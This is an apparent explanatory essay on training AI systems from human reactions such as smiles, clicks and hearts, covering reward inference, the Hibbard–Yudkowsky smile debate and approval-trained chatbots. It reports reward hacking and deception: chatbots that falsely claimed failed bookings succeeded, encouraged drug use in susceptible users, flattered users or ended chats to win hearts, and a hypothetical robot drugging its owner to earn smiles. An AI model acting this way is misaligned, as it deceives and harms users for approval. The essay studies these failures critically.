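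Suppose a chatbot shows people 1,000 pairs of answers, and they say which answer they prefer for 2 percent of the pairs. Those 20 labels carry about 11 bits of information in total, while reactions to all 1,000 pairs carry about 57. The labels would carry more than the reactions only if people labeled over 11 percent of the pairs.

This advantage depends heavily on how accurate the reactions are. The selection of measures probably inflated the 64 percent figure. Without it, accuracy was 61 percent, or 35 bits per 1,000 pairs. At 55 percent, 1,000 pairs would carry only 7 bits, less than the 20 labels carry.

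Combining weak signals can also give a reliable answer about a single pair. If 19 people have the same preference and each person's reaction has an independent 64 percent chance of matching it, the majority of their reactions will be right about 90 percent of the time, which is as accurate as one label.

### Why shared errors do not cancel out

The errors in people's reactions are often not independent. Suppose that people usually react more warmly to the answer they prefer, and do so 75 percent of the time. But in one pair out of five, the worse answer contains a joke. For those pairs, they react more warmly to the answer they prefer only 20 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they give an overall accuracy of

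0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.64,

the same as before. With hundreds of reactions to every pair, the majority will be right about nearly all the ordinary pairs and wrong about nearly all the pairs with a joke. The system's accuracy will therefore stop at about 80 percent. If reactions were 64 percent accurate for every pair, it would approach 100 percent. A designer who knows only the overall accuracy cannot tell which of these will happen.

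The same problem affects estimates of how good an output is. Suppose each reaction equals the true reward, plus a bias b that everyone shares, plus independent noise with variance σ². The average of n reactions then has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

If b is 1 and σ² is 100, the expected error is 2 with 100 reactions and 1.01 with 10,000, and it can't fall below 1 however many reactions are collected.

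A few explicit comparisons can reveal such a bias, so they can be more useful than their number of bits suggests. If people's answers keep contradicting their reactions to jokes, the system can learn to reverse its interpretation of those reactions, and it will then be right about 80 percent of pairs with a joke. Only about 4 of 20 randomly chosen pairs would contain a joke, so a designer who suspects that jokes are a problem should deliberately ask about those pairs.

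### Whether a reaction is a choice

To learn from answers and reactions together, a system needs a probability for each kind of signal under each possible reward function. For deliberate feedback, it can use the scheme by Jeon and colleagues that treats behaviour as an approximately rational choice, which they call reward-rational choice. Let C be the set of options a person has, and let ψ(c) be the robot behaviour that option c stands for. The probability that she picks c is

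P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ in C. In an explicit comparison, the options are the two outputs and each stands for itself, so this is the Bradley-Terry formula with a rationality coefficient.

The options a person could have chosen matter more when she gives an instruction. A robot told to stay out of the water could obey by standing still. Under reward-rational choice, the robot considers what else she could have said. She would have told it to stand still if she had wanted that, so the robot infers that she wants something else.

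Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential by considering a person who settles for an option that is good enough. Many patterns of choice would give her the same average reward. The exponential is the least predictable of these patterns, so it assumes as little as possible about her beyond how well she chooses. β is smaller when her standard is lower.

This works for many kinds of deliberate feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the scheme to model six, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations. An involuntary frown is harder to fit in. One could copy the scheme's treatment of punishment, which compares the robot's behaviour with what the person expected. The options would be to frown or not, and the formula would become

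P(frown) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (actual reward − expected reward))).

Suppose β is 1 and the robot takes a glass, which the person values at −3, when she expected something worth 0. The formula gives a 95 percent chance of a frown, which is plausible. But if the robot does what she expected, the formula still gives a 50 percent chance, which is too high because people don't frown half the time when nothing unexpected happens.

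A designer can fix this by adding a constant to the exponent. With a constant of 3, the chance of a frown is 5 percent when everything goes as expected and 50 percent when the robot takes the glass. This could be a reasonable observation model, but treating the frown as a choice no longer justifies it. A person who wants the better output has a reason to pick it in a comparison, but she isn't trying to get anything with a frown she is unaware of. Researchers would have to estimate the constant and β from recordings of people whose preferences they already know.

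Treating a reaction as a choice can also lead a robot to infer too much. Jeon and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn from which type of feedback a person chooses to give. If she switches the robot off when she could have nudged its arm, she presumably thought stopping it was better than correcting it. By the same logic, a robot that sees her frown in silence would infer that she considered speaking and decided the matter was too minor to mention, but this would be wrong if she did not know she was frowning.

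### Combining signals of different reliability

Whether a signal's probability comes from a theory of choice or from recordings, a system can combine it with others by multiplying:

P(all signals | r) = P(signal 1 | r, β₁) × P(signal 2 | r, β₂) × …

Each kind of signal has its own β, which describes how closely it follows the reward. Multiplying the signals' likelihoods assumes that their errors are independent given the reward.

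Suppose a system assigns equal probability to output A being better than output B by 1 and worse by 1. Each signal in favour of A multiplies the odds that A is better by exp β. For a label that is right 90 percent of the time, β is 2.2 and the odds change by a factor of 9. For a reaction that is right 64 percent of the time, β is 0.58 and the factor is 1.78. If a person says she prefers A but reacts twice in favour of B, the odds that A is better are 9 / (1.78 × 1.78), or 2.8 to 1, which is a probability of 74 percent.

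If the system wrongly treats reactions as equal to labels in reliability, the odds that she prefers A become 9 / (9 × 9), and it will assign a 90 percent probability to B. Counting one reaction twice can cause a smaller error. If the two reactions are two halves of one long frown, the second half adds no evidence, and the probability of A should be 84 percent.

The pizza study by Candon and colleagues combined explicit and implicit feedback. The robot handed ingredients to a person, who put them on the pizza. The person gave explicit feedback by pressing one button for good robot actions and another for bad ones. The implicit feedback was the person's own actions, each of which the robot interpreted as a choice over the other things the person could have done. The robot could use these actions because the researchers assumed that the same preferences applied to both jobs. For example, someone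 who puts the cheese on before the sauce will presumably want the robot to pass the cheese first.

In 100 simulated collaborations of ten pizzas each, the robot estimated eight weights describing a simulated person's preferences. Its final error, the distance between its estimate and the true weights, averaged 0.25 with feedback from buttons alone, 0.24 with feedback from actions alone and 0.15 with both.

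The researchers also gave the robot the wrong β for the person's actions. Its error usually rose, most of all when the simulated person was less consistent than the robot assumed. Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β is especially harmful. But underestimating it can be harmful too. When the simulated person always pressed the right button but the robot assumed that presses were almost random, the robot ended with an error of 0.44 using buttons alone, the worst in the experiment.

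Choosing a better β will not necessarily correct a bias, because β describes how noisy someone's choices are, not whether they lean in a particular direction. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, a system that had estimated β from their behaviour did about as badly as one that used a default value.

Candon and colleagues then had 21 people each make three pizzas with a real robot. Each person picked a preference from a list, so the researchers knew which preference the robot should learn. They used a practice pizza to estimate both values of β for each person. The last column of the table shows how often the robot would have acted against the person's preferences if it had used what it learned.

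| Feedback | Error in the weights | Actions against the person's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 1.01 | 47% |
| The person's actions | 0.91 | 33% |
| Both | 0.85 | 36% |

Combining the two gave the lowest error, but the differences between the three rows could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the person's actions alone did slightly better in the last column. The simulation was easier for the robot because the simulated person chose her actions by the formula that the robot assumed and pressed a button after every robot action, which real people don't reliably do.

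Even this modest result may not carry over to emotional reactions. The person adds an ingredient deliberately, and the robot's model includes the other ingredients she could have added. Learning from her facial expressions would require a different observation model and probably a much lower β.

In her dissertation, Candon also raises the problem of conflicting signals. For example, a robot hands Alice a topping and she smiles, but then Bob presses the "bad job" button and Alice looks sad. Multiplying the probabilities would not settle what to do, because the formula fits one reward function to every signal, and Alice and Bob may want different things.

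### Depending on labels

For most nonverbal signals, researchers need explicit answers twice, first to learn what the signals mean and then to test whether they got it right. Even for the drawing program that learned only from people's faces, the evidence that it worked came from other people choosing between sketches. The main alternative is to pay observers according to how well a machine does, but this works only for tasks with a score.

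A system with very few labels cannot use reactions well, because it cannot accurately measure how often they agree with a person's answers. Suppose someone's reactions agree with her answers 64 percent of the time in the long run. With 20 labels, the measured agreement will typically be off by about 11 percentage points, so her reactions could easily look useless. With 400 labels, the typical error is 2.4 points. Pooling labels from many people helps if they react in similar ways, but programs that interpret faces or brain signals often do much worse on new people.

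Testing against labels also hides the cases in which reactions would be most useful, because a reaction that disagrees with the person's answer counts as wrong. For example, the amnesiac patient's gasp at his faulty toaster would count as an error because he had no preference by the next morning. To show that reactions reveal something people's answers leave out, researchers would need a third measure, such as what people say after time to reflect.

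### Faults of explicit comparisons

Explicit comparisons are an imperfect standard. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer again in only 68 percent of 75 pairs. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

If each person has a stable preference and makes independent errors on each occasion, labels that are right 80 percent of the time would produce this result, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The true accuracy may be somewhat higher, because people could rate the two answers about the same the second time, which would count as a failure to repeat the preference. At 80 percent, a label carries 0.28 bits instead of 0.53, and the 20 labels in the earlier example would carry about 6 bits instead of 11.

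Errors in labels can also make reactions look less accurate than they are. If labels match people's preferences 80 percent of the time, reactions match them 73 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the two will agree only 64 percent of the time. Label errors can also make reactions look more accurate than they are. If a person clicks on an answer by mistake, her mouse movements will predict the click, and the prediction will count as correct even though she does not prefer that answer.

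The larger worry is that errors in explicit answers may be shared too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training chatbots on people's judgements. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and 0. The same person's ratings of two requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases.

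The people who rated harm less consistently gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. When the researchers removed the least consistent people, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of requests. Adding more raters of both kinds would not remove this difference.

It is less clear which group was right. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent whether or not she reads carefully, which could explain part of the pattern. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether excluding inconsistent people would produce a better model. Their evidence comes from ratings, and they expect more stable answers when people choose between two outputs that clearly differ in quality.

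They argue that some answers do not reflect a preference, because people will answer a question even if they have no opinion. Reactions may have an advantage here, because a person comparing two equally dull greetings must choose one if there is no "no preference" option, but her face can stay blank. A blank face is ambiguous, though, since her face may also stay blank when she is pleased.

People also miss errors that they could correct. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared AI-written texts, and the researchers secretly swapped each person's chosen text for the rejected one four times. Thirty-nine people noticed none of the swaps. This suggests that many people would not catch a mistake in their recorded answers, and according to the paper, standard RLHF training has no later step to correct one. The result does not prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because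 some people who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted the text they had really chosen.

*Aligning to Illusions* also mentions recent work on pupil size which suggests that some people who do not report a swap have noticed it at some level. If so, a nonverbal signal could help catch errors in explicit answers. Suppose a woman tells her robot that she prefers Monday's table layout, then looks dismayed when it lays the table that way. The robot has good reason to ask her again, though it should not conclude from her face that she prefers Tuesday's.

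## Training a system to produce good reactions

A robot that sees its owner look dismayed at the table it has laid can ask her what is wrong, using her expression as evidence about what she wants. If it instead treats a good expression as the goal, it could lay the table after she has gone to bed so that she never looks dismayed.

### Evidence and target

A system that uses reactions as evidence picks the action a with the highest value of

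Σ P(r | reactions so far) × r(a),

where the sum runs over the candidate reward functions r. A system that uses reactions as a target picks the action with the highest value of

E[reaction | a],

which is the average reaction it expects, with better reactions scored higher.

The two rules often pick the same action, but they differ when an action can improve a person's reaction without giving her what she wants. Suppose a robot could put a drug in its owner's tea that makes her smile 95 percent of the time, whatever else happens. A robot that uses smiles as a target would choose the drug over a good dinner that makes her smile 80 percent of the time. Now suppose the robot uses smiles as evidence, and its observation model includes the drug's effect. A smile after the drug is then equally likely under every candidate reward function, so the robot can't learn anything from it about what she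 wants. It therefore has no reason to give her the drug unless it already believes she wants it.

This protection fails if the observation model leaves out the drug, because the robot would then take the smiles as proof that she loved the dinner.

The program that learned from the faces of people watching a taxi used their reactions as evidence of which objects were valuable, and then pursued those objects. The drawing program that Jaques and colleagues trained on smiles used the smiles as a target, but it could affect people only through its sketches.

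A signal can accurately reflect a person's preferences for nearly every action and still be a bad target for a system to maximize. Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 ways to spend the evening, and its owner's smiles accurately reflect what the owner wants for 999 of them. A researcher who tested ten options at random would have a 1 percent chance of including the exception. But if the exception produces the most smiles, a robot that searches all 1,000 options for the most smiles will always choose it.

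### The case for rewarding smiles

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, made an early proposal to use people's reactions as a training target. Hibbard (2001) argued in *Super-intelligent Machines* that fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would not make machines safe, because rules are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could search them for loopholes. He wanted to shape what machines value instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this learned ability into more intelligent machines as a permanent source of reward.

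Jaques and colleagues similarly claimed in 2018 that an AI motivated by people's expressed satisfaction would be less likely to act against human interests. Neither paper gives a formal argument, but the case seems to need four premises.

1. A machine can recognise satisfaction from the way people look and sound.
2. People usually look satisfied when they get what they want.
3. If engineers reward a machine for signs of satisfaction, it will act to produce them.
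4. The most effective way for the machine to produce them is to give people what they want.

The second premise is only roughly true, since people smile for many other reasons and sometimes choose what feels worse. Hibbard partly allowed for this by suggesting that machines also predict people's future happiness, health and wealth. The third premise is uncertain because training strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. A machine might learn habits that pleased its trainers and keep them even when other behaviour would produce more smiles.

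The fourth premise depends on what the machine can do. A robot that can only cook and clean has few ways to make its owner smile other than cooking and cleaning as she likes, but a machine that can make drugs, control what people see or alter their brains has many more.

Hibbard saw part of this danger and warned that a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. If three people have happiness scores of 9, 8 and 1 out of 10, the average is 6, but it rises to 8.5 if the unhappiest person dies. He later suggested counting a dead person as maximally unhappy. The third person's death would then count as a score of 0 and lower the average to 5.7, so the machine would have no reason to cause it. This corrects how the machine combines people's scores, but the machine could still raise each score in ways people do not want.

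### Yudkowsky's objection and Hibbard's reply

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against the fourth premise in an email exchange with Hibbard. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes him as saying that a machine trained on happy expressions could reach its goal with a euphoria drug or by building vast numbers of tiny mannequins. He argued that the machine would seem to work well until it was powerful enough to do either. In a later book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

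Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could easily tell them apart, and that the question was which of them it would count as a positive example. If the training pictures show human smiles marked "plus" and dogs, cats and boats marked "minus", they fit the rule "a smiling person" and the rule "anything shaped like a smile" equally well. No training picture shows a smiley, so the data don't determine how the machine will classify one.

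Hibbard replied that people broadly agree on such classifications, and that a machine could learn to agree with them. In a June 2006 email, *Re: Two draft papers*, he pointed to a 2004 design in which the recognition of happiness is no longer fixed. One part of the machine keeps learning to recognise human happiness and is rewarded when people agree with its judgments. Another part learns how to behave and is rewarded when the first part recognises happiness. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because tiny loudspeakers playing "Yes! Good job!" might then count as agreement. Hibbard answered that people agree almost unanimously on what counts as a human, and that a tiny smiley clearly doesn't count as one.

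Hibbard was right that a capable machine can learn what people mean by a smile. Today's AI models can already explain why a smiley is not a happy person. But if the reward comes from a detector that responds to smileys, a machine that understands the difference still earns the reward by producing them, and its understanding may help it find more cases that fool the detector. Yudkowsky was right about this gap between what a machine knows and what earns it reward. His scenario of a galaxy filled with smileys is more speculative, because it depends on how a particular detector treats objects unlike its training data and on whether the machine ends up pursuing the detector's output.

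The drug is a harder case for Hibbard because the detector is correct. A real person is smiling, and she may feel happy. In 2003 he replied that an intelligent machine would think about the long term and learn that happiness goes with friends, freedom and a loving family, while unhappiness goes with loneliness and drug addiction. He compared it to a baby whose simple liking for its mother's warmth and milk grows into a rich set of values. He added that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

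That fairly describes how people develop, but the machine may develop differently. Drug addiction usually makes people unhappy in the end, so people who think ahead have a reason to avoid it. They would not have that reason to avoid a drug that kept them content for life.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) accepted a version of this objection. He wrote that his machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley argument, which he now called moot. By then both men thought the fourth premise was false for a sufficiently powerful machine.

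### Inverse reward design for reactions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat a designer's stated reward as evidence of what she wants only in the environments where she tested it. Their idea also applies to reactions, although they did not use it that way. A robot's recordings of its owner smiling at meals are evidence of what she wants from meals. The robot should remain uncertain about what she wants from kinds of events that have never happened.

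Suppose the robot has served 40 meals, of which its owner liked 30 and the robot burnt 10. It considers two reward functions.

| Event | Reward if she minds being drugged | Reward if she only wants to feel good |
|---|---|---|
| Meal she likes | 2 | 2 |
| Burnt meal | −1 | −1 |
| Drug in her tea | −10 | 5 |

Under both, she smiles at 80 percent of the meals she likes and 10 percent of burnt ones. If she smiled at 24 of the 30 good meals and 1 of the 10 burnt ones, the probability of that record, meal by meal, is

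0.8²⁴ × 0.2⁶ × 0.1 × 0.9⁹

whichever reward function is true. The smiles therefore leave the robot's initial probabilities as they were, and so would another thousand meals.

Those initial probabilities may be badly wrong. Suppose the robot starts with only a 10 percent probability that she minds being drugged. The drug then has an expected reward of 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, compared with 2 for a good meal, so a robot that maximises expected reward would drug her. A cautious robot that compares the worst cases, −10 for the drug and 2 for the meal, would cook the meal instead.

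Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss a pitfall in comparing worst cases. Only differences between rewards matter, so subtracting 20 from every number in the right-hand column doesn't change which option ranks highest in that column. But the worst case is now −18 for a good meal and −15 for the drug, so the cautious robot would choose the drug. To avoid this, the robot has to measure both columns from a common reference point. If that point is a good meal, a good meal is worth 0 in both columns and the drug is worth −12 in one and +3 in the other, so the robot cooks again, whatever constant anyone subtracts. Of the three reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried in their grid world, the average behaviour in training worked best.

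Caution also depends on the robot considering the right possibilities. If no candidate reward function includes a dislike of being drugged, drugging the owner will look harmless even in the worst case. The robot must also notice that the drug is new. If it records the event only as "served tea", it will expect the usual reaction to tea. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar might not call an ambulance the first time its owner collapses, so it would need exceptions for emergencies and a way to ask about other new situations.

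None of this restrains a robot whose goal is to make its owner smile, because the robot can be quite sure that the drug will do that even if it is uncertain what she wants.

### Chatbots trained for approval

No published experiment has tested a powerful machine whose goal is to make people smile. The closest evidence comes from chatbots that companies and researchers trained to win users' approval. These chatbots learned from clicks, ratings or simulated users rather than from faces, pulses or brain signals, so they provide evidence about training systems to produce good reactions, but not about using any particular bodily signal.

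Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models, now several generations old, on approval from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user could not see the failure. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

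In another task, users told the chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2 percent of users approved of being encouraged to give in, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving the others sound advice. Average behaviour can therefore look good while a few people get dangerous advice. After training, the chatbots often scored no worse on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

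The researchers tried to correct the problem by mixing in safety data, but this had little effect even when it made up 75 percent of the training data. They also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but it learned subtler ways to steer users away from booking.

The researchers designed the simulated users to approve of harmful replies. The experiments therefore show how such approval affects a system trained on it, but they don't measure how often real people give it.

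Meta has tested a milder version with real people. Users of its chatbot can add a heart to a reply, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a program on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained directly on hearts, the program's average score closely tracked the change in real hearts, with a correlation of 0.95.

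The researchers then used the score as part of the reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions on at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in real hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In one case, it answered a user's greeting by wishing them a wonderful day and ending the chat.

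The program correctly predicted that people would give more hearts, but the link between hearts and helpfulness weakened, so a more accurate predictor of hearts would not solve the problem. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness. However, the helpfulness score is a prediction of paid raters' judgements, and some users may have been glad to accept slightly less helpful replies in exchange for warmth. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

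The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it after three days.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Because it made several changes together, nobody can say how much the ratings contributed. Before the release, the people who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because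 of users' approval, which it later called the wrong decision.

*RLVER* (2025) comes closer to rewarding emotion directly. A simulated user's emotion score, from 0 to 100, changes after each of the chatbot's replies, and the chatbot's reward is the final score divided by 100. The score follows set rules, which should make it harder to exploit than a learned reward model. But suppose the simulated user asks about a hopeless business plan, and praise raises her score to 90 while an honest answer leaves it at 40. The chatbot then gets a reward of 0.9 for praise and 0.4 for honesty, no matter how accurately the simulator tracks her mood.

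Sycophancy was still a problem in late 2026. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites experiments in which AI systems endorsed people's actions more often than other people did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that models are more sycophantic when users' messages have emotional content, which is when a system that reads emotions would have the most information to use. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that when training rewards affirmation, models confuse comforting someone with agreeing with them.

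Some of what these tests count as sycophancy may be good manners. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) found in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that replies a test classified as more socially sycophantic were also more receptive, meaning that they engaged with the other person's view in ways that help people who disagree. A designer who penalised every warm reply could produce a chatbot that is honest but needlessly cold.

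### When people know their reactions count

People may change their reactions once they learn that a system responds to them. The museum visitors who taught a program to play Super Mario moved their mouths more when they believed their expressions counted. If frowning stops a robot, its owner may start to frown on purpose, using the frown as a command.

This can make reactions more informative, but it changes what they mean. In the example of the half-full glass, a frown raised the probability that the owner minds losing it from 50 to 75 percent. If she now frowns 95 percent of the time when she minds and 5 percent when she doesn't, the robot will still estimate 75 percent, although the correct figure is 95.

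A polite guest who never frowns causes the opposite error. Her blank face doesn't show whether she minds the robot taking a glass, but the robot halves the odds that she minds each time it takes one and sees no frown. After three glasses, it puts the probability that she minds at 11 percent, when it should still be 50.

When several people share a machine, they also have a reason to exaggerate their reactions. If a robot plays whichever film gets the biggest smiles, a child who slightly prefers the cartoon can get it chosen by smiling broadly at it. Some people may even try to teach a system bad behaviour. Han and colleagues describe users' feedback as occasionally adversarial, and Williams and colleagues list deliberate steering among the reasons approval can be a poor guide.

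Other users stop reacting because they stop chatting. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people who noticed flattery gave up conversation with chatbots and used them only for practical tasks. Losing their reactions could bias later training. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users like flattery and 400 dislike it. If half of those who dislike it stop chatting, the share of remaining users who like it rises from 60 to 75 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. A company that trains on the remaining users' reactions would then have more reason to make its chatbot flatter people.

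### Consent and the law

People can decline to compare two outputs, but they cannot stop their bodies from producing signals such as a pulse, and they may not know that a camera is interpreting their faces. In most of the experiments on bodily signals, volunteers knew that researchers were recording them. A household robot would also film visitors, who have not agreed to be recorded. Hibbard's plan would go much further, since he expected intelligent machines to keep in constant contact with everyone through computers in every significant object.

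Agreeing to a recording is also different from agreeing to every use of it. A woman might let a robot watch her face to learn how she likes the table laid, but object if it used the same recordings to work out when she is easiest to persuade. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* raises a similar worry about chatbots that adjust to users' emotions to keep them engaged, for reasons the users cannot see.

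Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban remains in force in late 2026, and companies that break it risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

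The exceptions are narrow. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission said general monitoring of workers' stress does not qualify as a safety measure. A factory robot that slows down when a worker's heart signals suggest stress could therefore be illegal unless it is needed to prevent injuries. Fatigue and pain do not count as emotions under the Act, so the ban does not cover a system that only detects when a lorry driver is getting tired.

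Outside work and education, the Act generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Its high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. A separate duty to tell people when an emotion recognition system is used on them took effect in August 2026, with an exception for some law enforcement uses.

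The EU AI Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices and heartbeats, so the Commission's guidelines exclude systems that infer emotions only from written text. The chatbots that learned to flatter people or say goodbye too soon learned from thumbs ratings and heart reactions, which are not biometric data. The ban on emotion recognition would therefore not have applied to them, even in a workplace.
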